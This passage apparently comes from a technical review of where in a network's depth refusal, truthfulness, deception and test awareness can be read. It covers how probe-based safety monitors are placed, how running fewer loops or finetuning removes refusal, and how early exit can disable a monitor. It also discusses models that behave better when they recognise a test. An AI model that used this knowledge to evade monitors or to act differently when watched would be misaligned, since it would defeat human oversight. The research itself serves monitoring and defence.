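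The evidence for such a narrow location is weaker than the six-out-of-six result makes it look. On its own, this group of layers produced only 13 refusals out of 100 in the Qwen pair, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23. In the Llama pair, the group never produced more than 2 out of 30. On one Llama test set, no group produced any refusals, so a tie-break decided the order.

Copying larger pieces of the network also gave conflicting results. In the Qwen pair, copying the second half produced 44 refusals out of 100, while copying the first half produced 24. In the Llama pair, copying the first half produced 18 refusals out of 30 on one test set, while copying the second half produced none. The models in both pairs have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so these results can't show whether the location moves with size.

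*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allows one comparison between sizes. Lee and colleagues copied hidden states from a model that refuses into a version of it that no longer refused, and recorded the earliest layer at which copying restored at least half of the refusals it could restore. This was layer 16 of 32 in OLMo-2 7B and layer 20 of 40 in OLMo-2 13B, about halfway through both. The position varied more between model families. It was about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5 14B and four-fifths of the way through Yi-1.5 9B. They also found that finetuning can undo refusal without changing the layers where they had located refusal.

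*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) provides some further evidence that safety-relevant computation happens in the middle of the network. It reports that a defence against harmful prompts, tested on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, works best at mid-depth.

The best layer also depends on which token the probe reads. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) selected one layer for the end of the prompt and another for the chain of thought.

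| Model | Layers | End of prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 32 | 15 (0.47) | 23 (0.72) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 28 | 17 (0.61) | 21 (0.75) |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 17 (0.47) | 23 (0.64) |

GPT-OSS 20B showed the same order, with layer 15 for the prompt and layer 19 for the chain of thought. A monitor tuned on prompts may therefore read from a layer that is too early once the model starts reasoning.

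Some studies exclude the last fifth of the network's layers when they search for refusal, so they cannot show whether refusal is readable there. *COSMIC* (2025) attributes this rule to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also uses it, to avoid layers whose states feed almost directly into the output matrix.

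### Truth and deception

The best evidence on size comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026). The study used pairs of short factual statements, such as one that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) and one that he served in the Marine Corps (false). Wu and Wei trained a linear probe at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 base models, using 100,000 labelled statements and only the last token of each. The last column shows how much higher the error (1 − AUROC) was at the final layer than at the best layer.

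| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Extra error at final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.018 |

The best layer moves later roughly in proportion to the total number of layers. If judging a statement took a fixed number of layers, the best layer in the 72B model would still be around layer 16, at a relative depth of 0.2. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, and their best layers are only one layer apart despite the fivefold difference in parameters. The 14B and 32B models are equally wide, but the 32B model has 16 more layers and its best layer is 14 layers later. The position therefore seems to depend much more on depth than on width.

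The best layer is at the greatest relative depth in the 72B model, so it may come later in very large models. One model isn't enough to establish that, especially as the 3B model's best layer is at a relative depth of 0.75.

A model can read a false statement without trying to deceive anyone, so recognising a falsehood is different from detecting a lie. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying deception by having four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two DeepSeek models built on Qwen2.5, write arguments for right and wrong answers to MMLU questions. They then trained probes on the last token of each argument to tell the two kinds apart.

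Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network at every size. It stayed under 70% in models below 3 billion parameters, compared with 50% for guessing, so the position of their peak is less informative. The Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached about 80%, and the 7B DeepSeek model reached about 90%. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer when instructed to may not be true deception.

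A larger reasoning model gives a similar result. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) tested classifiers for strategic deception at all 64 layers of QwQ-32B and found that they performed best and most consistently in layers 39 to 50 (relative depths of 0.61 to 0.78).

Other parts of building such a monitor may be harder than choosing the right layer. Across 2,000 deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the design of the system prompt (the instructions given to the model before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer did. Different probes also worked best for different kinds of deception, so a probe at the best layer could still miss kinds of lies missing from its training examples.

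### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test could behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Two studies used nearly the same method to look for the layer where a probe best detects this recognition. They built a probe direction at each layer from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts, then tested it on 400 other prompts, some from tests and some typical of ordinary use.

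*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) covered 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The best layers were generally in the early to middle part of the network, though the pattern varied by model family. Gemma-3 27B was an exception, peaking at layer 3. The researchers left Qwen out of their main analysis because its results looked anomalous and earlier work suggested that its training data included some test data.

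*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and found that the best layer moved substantially with model size.

| Model | Relative depth of best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | 0.75 |
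| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The 14B result suggests that the probe is detecting which words a prompt contains. This is a simpler explanation than Manek's, which is that larger models may represent a test as a general property of the prompt and can detect it early. A relative depth of 0.02 means the first of 48 layers, and Manek describes reading hidden states before each layer's attention block. At that point no information has moved between tokens, so each vector depends only on its own token, and a probe cannot detect whether the model has understood that it is in a test.

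In Gemma 2 27B, even the probe at the best layer barely beats guessing, so that layer's position could easily be due to chance. Llama 3.2 1B has the strongest probe result of all, but when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test, it was right only 51% of the time. The probes may be detecting differences in style that the models don't connect with being tested.

Chaudhary and colleagues also found an early peak in Qwen2.5 32B, at layer 2. This supports the measurement but not Manek's explanation, because both studies used the same test prompts. Manek found no signs that the models had memorised these prompts, but differences in wording could still explain the peak. Activation patching, or test and non-test prompts with closely matched wording, would help separate recognition from the effect of wording.

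### What the use of depth implies for monitors

If late layers mostly refine the prediction for the current token, then anything the model reuses for later tokens, such as a plan to mislead someone over several sentences, should be readable before those layers. This is an inference from the earlier measurements of depth use, and no study here tests it directly.

The truth probes fit this inference. In every Qwen2.5 model, the error rises again after the best layer, as it would if late layers replaced information about the statement with information about the next token. The best layers are also close to where Hu and colleagues, using the cosine measure, placed the change from building features to refining predictions:

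| Qwen2.5 model | Best layer for truth | Cosine change on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 7B | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 14B | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 32B | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The match is suggestive, but it may be a coincidence. The truth-probe results come from base models, and the cosine figures come from instruction-tuned ones. On GSM8K the cosine changed later, and the order of the four models was different. The inference may also fail for a model such as Qwen 3 32B, which seemed to use all its layers.

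If neighbouring layers make noisy versions of the same correction, an explanation based on one layer will leave out most of the mechanism. The refusal experiments fit this, since no single group of four layers transferred more than 13 refusals out of 100, while all the feed-forward blocks together transferred 61. Boxo and colleagues found something similar within single layers. After they removed the direction a deception probe had used, a newly trained probe could still detect deception. They found about 20 such directions in Qwen2.5 3B and nearly 100 in the 14B model.

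Detecting a property is easier than explaining it, because a probe can work from one good copy of the information. Wu and Wei compared their single-layer probe with one that reads every layer and every token. With a million labelled statements, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher in the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 higher in the 32B and 72B models. With only 32 labels, the all-layer probe did worse than the single-layer probe at every model size. In a large model, a probe on one well-chosen layer therefore detects falsehood about as well as a probe on all of them.

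The information seems to be easier to read in larger models for some reason other than their extra layers. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models, where the two models in each pair had the same number of layers but different sizes. On all six safety tasks, the single-layer probe made fewer errors on the larger model of each pair, and the average improvement was close to what their formula predicts from parameter counts.

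### Why developers still have to search for the layer

Relative depth is a reasonable starting point for placing some monitors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses it to match layers between models of different depths. But even among the truth probes, the best position ranges from 0.64 to 0.80 of the model's depth, a difference of about 13 layers in an 80-layer model. The best position also changes with the property, the model family and the token, and test awareness has no reliable default position.

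Searching for the best layer takes fairly little compute, because one pass through a model produces the hidden states of every layer. *EmoRSS* (2026), which studies unnecessary refusals, trains a separate refusal probe at each layer and keeps the best. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests all 32 layers of its model and picks the earliest one with the highest AUROC on the training data alone. Using the final test data to pick the layer would exaggerate a monitor's accuracy, because the best of 32 noisy scores is partly luck.

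Another option is to probe several layers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes for sabotage and deception on six layers, at relative depths of 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9. This takes more compute than a single probe but makes the monitor less dependent on the choice of any one layer.

### Models that run fewer layers need their own safety tests

Shortening a model to save computing time could change its safety as well as its accuracy. The clearest measurements come from looped models, where a developer can change the number of loops without retraining. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tested Ouro models, which normally run four loops. The table shows how often two of them gave real help with harmful requests, counting only coherent answers, and how many of 120 GSM8K problems they solved.

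| Model | Loops | Helped with harmful requests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 3.8% | 77.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 3.5% | 80.0% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 5.4% | 78.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 34.4% | 51.7% |

At half depth, the smaller model kept 89% of its mathematical accuracy but helped with harmful requests about five times as often. A benchmark of ordinary skills would not reveal most of that change. The larger model was much less affected at two loops, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

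Probes on the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at low depth. On the smaller model, a probe did so with an AUROC of 0.967 after a single loop, compared with 0.986 after four. A monitor could therefore flag a harmful request even when the model no longer refuses it. The models' own early-exit rule offered no such protection, because it gave harmful requests barely more loops than harmless ones. At the setting that exits earliest, the smaller model ran an average of 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones.

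Safety training at several loop counts largely solved the problem in Huginn, another looped model, which normally runs about 32 loops. When Azizi and colleagues trained only the output of the final loop, the model helped with 19.4% of harmful requests when run for four loops. When they trained the model at randomly chosen loop counts, it helped with at most 4% at every count from 1 to 32.

Ordinary models behaved differently when Azizi and colleagues deleted layers without healing. They measured refusal as the gap between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests. Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of this gap but only 63% of its mathematical accuracy after losing two of its 28 layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also lost a larger share of its mathematical accuracy than of its refusal gap when one layer was deleted. Qwen3-1.7B neither refused selectively nor gave useful answers after losing half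 its layers.

These results are reassuring only for small models that had a few layers removed and were not healed. Healing is a form of finetuning, which can weaken refusal, so a pruned model that passes a safety test may need retesting after healing.

Early exit can also disable a monitor. Suppose a probe reads layer 21 of a 32-layer model, and an easy token exits at layer 16. The model never computes the layer-21 state for that token. If the model copies the layer-16 state upwards, as CALM does, the probe receives an input unlike those it was trained on. Self-speculative decoding avoids this problem because the full model checks every token.

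## Do interpretability findings carry over from small models to large ones?

Researchers often study small models because the experiments cost less, and hope that the findings also hold for large ones. Suppose they find that an attention head in layer 9 of a 12-layer model copies a person's name to the end of a sentence. Four parts of this finding might carry over to a larger model:

- **Position:** copying happens about three-quarters of the way through the network.
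- **Features:** the hidden states represent the name in a related way.
- **Algorithm:** the model rules out the wrong name and then copies the right one.
- **Components:** one particular head does the copying.

Findings about where in a model something happens carry over roughly, if location is measured as a fraction of the model's depth. Many features carry over within a model family, but not all. Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters use largely the same algorithm for one simple task. The exact components that perform a task don't carry over, and they can change even while a single model trains.

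### Comparing hidden states with CKA

Two models usually have hidden states of different widths, so researchers can't compare them value by value. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for neural networks, instead tests whether texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Researchers run the same n texts through both models, store the hidden states as the rows of two matrices, X and Y, and subtract each column's mean. In the linear version,

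CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling either model's hidden states doesn't change it.

CKA can be high even when a larger model has features that a small one lacks, if those features account for little of the variation. For example, suppose two models process a statement and a question in English, and the same two texts in French. The small model has one value per text, 1 for English and −1 for French. The larger model has the same value plus a second one, 1 for statements and −1 for questions. CKA is then 16 / (4 × 5.66), or 0.71. If the second value were only 0.5 for statements and −0.5 for questions, CKA would be 0.97.

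A low CKA score can also be misleading. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving a single example far enough away can bring the score close to zero in a large dataset, even if everything else is identical. They also changed networks' CKA scores substantially with little effect on the networks' behavior.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can score wide models as similar by chance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that standard CKA reported similarity between random matrices when they had many more columns than rows. For two random matrices with n rows and d columns, the expected score is about d/(n + d). With one row for each of 1,024 texts, the score is about 0.60 at a width of 1,536 columns and 0.89 at 8,192. Real hidden states vary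 mostly along fewer directions, so their chance score is lower, but it still tends to grow with width. Debiased CKA largely removes this problem. It can underestimate similarity when researchers sample only some of a network's neurons, as *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows, but in an open-weight language model they can read every value.

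Deeper models also get an unfair advantage when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers. Two 28-layer models offer 784 pairs and two 80-layer models offer 6,400, so the highest score is more likely to be high by luck. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both width and depth by shuffling the examples in one model and repeating the whole analysis. If 95% of the shuffled scores fall below τ, the corrected score is

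corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with τ = 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, where earlier work had reported that more capable models become more alike. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Claims that larger models are more alike are therefore more reliable when based on shared neighbours, the measure that Wolfram and Schein used, than on uncorrected CKA. The width problem has less effect on finding which layers match, because all the layers of a model have the same width.

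### Layers match at roughly the same relative depth

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) used CKA to compare image classifiers of different depths and widths. In networks that were large relative to their training data, many consecutive layers had nearly the same hidden states. Layers outside this block resembled layers at a similar relative depth in other networks, but layers inside it did not, even when the networks differed only in their random starting weights. A finding about a layer in such a block might therefore not carry over even to another model of the same size.

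*Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) found a similar match by depth in language models. It compared Llama-2 chat models of different sizes on programming problems. The layers most similar by CKA were those in corresponding positions, from shallow to deep.

Representations in different models also become more similar with depth. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared 23 language models after transforming their hidden states with the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how sensitive a model's computation is to small changes. Between models from different families, debiased CKA, a similarity measure, rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 60% to 87% of the way through the network. In late layers, similarity was higher for larger models, and a tenfold increase in parameters raised a shared-neighbour score by 0.068, on a scale where 0 is chance.

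Different models' representations may be similar in early layers mainly because those layers receive the same words. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that at the first layer, models' representations were almost as similar for scrambled sentences as for intact ones, but at deeper layers they were less similar for scrambled sentences. For paraphrases, the similarity came closer to that for intact sentences at deeper layers.

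Wolfram and Schein found that layers correspond unevenly between Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers). The early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model matched only a few in the smaller one. They suggest that models of any size need a similar number of layers to parse their input.

The reported one-to-one region covers roughly the first 15 to 20 layers, which is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that the best matches stay close to equal relative depth. Layer 15 has a relative depth of 0.47 in Mistral and 0.19 in Llama. The one-to-one region may be shorter than reported, at least in smaller models.

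The type of text also matters. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar hidden states at all depths on web text, but their later layers differed on prompts that gave instructions. Layers matched on web text may therefore be a poor guide for a chat monitor. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out that shuffling can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of texts.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) provide a direct comparison of relative and absolute depth in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. For each pair of models, they fixed a layer in the smaller one and chose the layer in the larger one whose hidden states correlated most strongly with that layer's. The last two columns show the layer that matching by relative or absolute depth would have given.

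| Models | Layer in smaller model | Best match in larger model | Same relative depth | Same absolute depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3 of 6 | 4 of 12 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 6 of 12 | 10 of 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 20 of 26 | 33 of 42 | 32 | 20 |

Relative depth was a better guide than absolute depth for GPT-2 and a much better one for Gemma. For the tiny Pythia models, absolute depth was slightly better.

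### From layer 14 of 28 to a 64-layer model

Suppose a probe works best at layer 14 of a 28-layer model, and a developer wants to build the same probe for a 64-layer model from the same family. There are at least three reasonable guesses:

| Assumption | Calculation | Layer to try |
|---|---|---|
| Same absolute depth | 14 | 14 |
| First 10 layers match one to one, the rest stretch evenly | 10 + 4 × 54/18 | 22 |
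| Same relative depth | 14/28 × 64 | 32 |

Layer 32 is the best single guess. Results from truth probes in Qwen2.5 support it. The best layer in the 28-layer 7B model was 19, which is at the same relative depth as layer 43 in the 64-layer 32B model, where the actual best was 45. But the guess could easily be off by several layers. In the three pairs that Chen and colleagues matched, the best layer was between 0.17 earlier and 0.02 later in relative depth than predicted. Errors of that size would put the best layer anywhere from 21 to 33.

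The developer should therefore train a probe at every layer and use the guess mainly as a check. If the probe at layer 5 worked best, it might be detecting particular words instead of the intended property.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. A sweep takes more compute for steering because the model has to generate new text for every layer tested, so it makes sense to start near the relative-depth guess and test every few layers. Another option is to align models by a landmark, as in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which divides each model at the layer where a probe first predicts better than chance whether the model's answer will be correct.

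### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

If two models represent the same features along different directions, a linear map should be able to translate between them. Csordás and colleagues used such maps to find matching layers. Other researchers use them to move interpretability tools from one model to another. They run the same texts through both models and fit

h(large) ≈ M h(small) + b

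To move a steering vector v to the larger model, they multiply it by M. A probe needs a map N in the opposite direction. If w holds the probe's weights in the small model, then

w · (N h(large)) = (Nᵀw) · h(large)

so Nᵀw is a probe for the large model. If the larger model stored every feature at twice the length, M would double the steering vector and Nᵀ would halve the probe's weights. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses both rules.

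In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that such a map exists between models that share a tokenizer and training data. In one example, they moved a vector that steers a model toward talking about dogs from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B, and the larger model continued an unrelated sentence by mentioning a dog-catcher and fleas.

Feature directions from layer 20 of the two models were also related more closely than random directions would be. Layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one, so a linear relation between two layers doesn't show that they are at the same relative depth.

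Chen and colleagues tested how much information such a map preserves. They ran one model up to the chosen layer, translated its hidden state into the other model's space, and ran the other model's remaining layers on the result. The table gives the loss on web text. In the last column, the larger model's state is translated into the smaller model's space and back.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Small starts, large finishes | Large starts, small finishes | Large to small and back |
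|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

In GPT-2, the larger model's later layers could use the small model's states almost as well as the small model itself could. In Gemma, feeding the smaller model's states into the 9B model's later layers gave a perplexity about 2.5 times that of the 9B model alone. Even mapping the 9B model's own states into the smaller model's space and back raised perplexity by about 35%, so the smaller space can't represent some of what the 9B model uses.

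Tools that depend on a single direction transferred better than whole hidden states. On eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M and used without retraining on Pythia 160M was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that made Gemma-2 2B answer in another language also worked on average in Gemma-2 9B. They did better for more common languages, working about as well as the larger model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

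*VERS* (2026) extends the steering test to models with up to 235 billion parameters. It took a direction from Qwen3 1.7B that reduces self-doubt in written reasoning and mapped it into larger Qwen3 models. At every size tested, the direction shortened the reasoning and reduced the number of doubting paragraphs, though its strength had to be tuned for each model. In the 36-layer 8B model, steering at layers 22 to 30 worked about equally well, but steering at layer 18, the midpoint, was too weak.

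*VERS* also used a more detailed tool, a system trained on the 1.7B model that describes hidden states in words and rebuilds the states from the descriptions. This tool transferred only partly to larger models. The rebuilt states explained 63% of the variance on the 1.7B model, but only 33% to 39% when linear maps were used to apply the system to models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger models. A small model can therefore supply a direction that controls a much larger one without fully capturing what the larger one represents.

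### Which features transfer?

Sparse autoencoders, another common tool, rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. When Chen and colleagues moved one from Gemma-2 2B to the 9B model, it left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. A transferred autoencoder was more useful as a starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, it reached high accuracy with 30% to 50% less computing power than one trained from scratch, counting the computing power used for the map.

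Chen and colleagues also compared two types of features in the GPT-2 pair. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to a text's subject matter tended to transfer either very well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use much of their extra width for more specific concepts. If so, some concepts in large models can't be found by studying small ones.

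However, a failed match doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights. Only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 appeared in every version, so two models could differ far less than their dictionaries suggest.

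### The same algorithm in different heads

A circuit is a small set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with the connections between them, that is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They required each circuit to keep at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the signals on all other connections with signals from a different prompt.

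They studied one task in most detail. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The Pythia models do this in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Others use this to direct later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the end, while copy-suppression heads lower the score for "John".

Tigges and colleagues tested each step by disrupting the heads responsible and comparing the effect with that of disrupting everything that could feed into the same point. The heads in the proposed algorithm generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and those in the last step for more than 70%. This held for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences. For example, the larger models used heads that specialise in detecting duplicate words, unlike the 160M model.

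This is good evidence that a simple algorithm can carry over to models 17 times as large, but the tasks were easy. All but the smallest model performed about equally well by the end of training, so the larger ones probably didn't need a different method. Tigges and colleagues say the pattern may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

The individual heads were much less stable. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". While Pythia 160M was training, its main successor head, in layer 5, lost this function as a head in layer 11 gained it. The function moved across half of the model's 12 layers without an obvious change in performance. Circuits also had more components in larger models, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 on the four tasks.

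Circuits differ between model families as well. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared the circuits in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The circuits were 52% to 82% similar in structure.

### Circuits in larger and newer models

Methods for finding circuits work on much larger models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Standard methods, including activation patching, identified a small set of heads and feed-forward blocks that determine the letter.

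Explaining what those heads compute was harder. Some seemed to track an answer's place in the list, such as third, but this explained only part of their behaviour when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels. The study shows that the tools carry over to a model with 70 billion parameters, but it doesn't test whether a smaller model uses the same algorithm.

Circuits don't always become more scattered as models grow. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, in which groups of attention heads share keys and values. Circuits were more concentrated in Qwen2.5 on three tasks, including factual recall. Above a certain size, Qwen2.5's recall circuit narrowed to a single bottleneck. Venkatesh attributes the difference to attention design, but the two model families also differ in training data and other ways. Comparing models that differ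 only in how heads share keys and values would be a stronger test.

### Spreading a computation shrinks each part's effect

A larger model can use the same algorithm as a small one even if no single component seems to matter. Suppose a small model gives "Mary" a logit 3 higher than "John", and one attention head accounts for the whole difference. If these are the only two candidates, "Mary" has a probability of 95%, and removing the head lowers it to 50%.

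Now suppose a deeper model produces the same logit difference with six heads in different layers, each adding 0.5. Removing one head leaves a difference of 2.5 logits, and the probability of "Mary" falls only to 92%. Removing all six lowers it to 50%, as before.

| What the experimenter removes | Drop in the probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|
| The only head in the small model | 45 points |
| One of six heads in the large model | 3 points |
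| All six heads in the large model | 45 points |

An experimenter who ignored effects below 5 points would find the copying step in the small model and miss it in the large one. Adding up the individual effects wouldn't fix this, because six drops of about 3 points each total only 17 points.

Meng and colleagues avoided this problem in their fact tracing by restoring ten neighbouring blocks at once. To compare models of different depths, researchers can patch groups of layers that cover about the same share of each network, such as 4 layers of 28 and 9 of 64. They should also test single layers, because patching only groups would hide a bottleneck like the one Venkatesh found.
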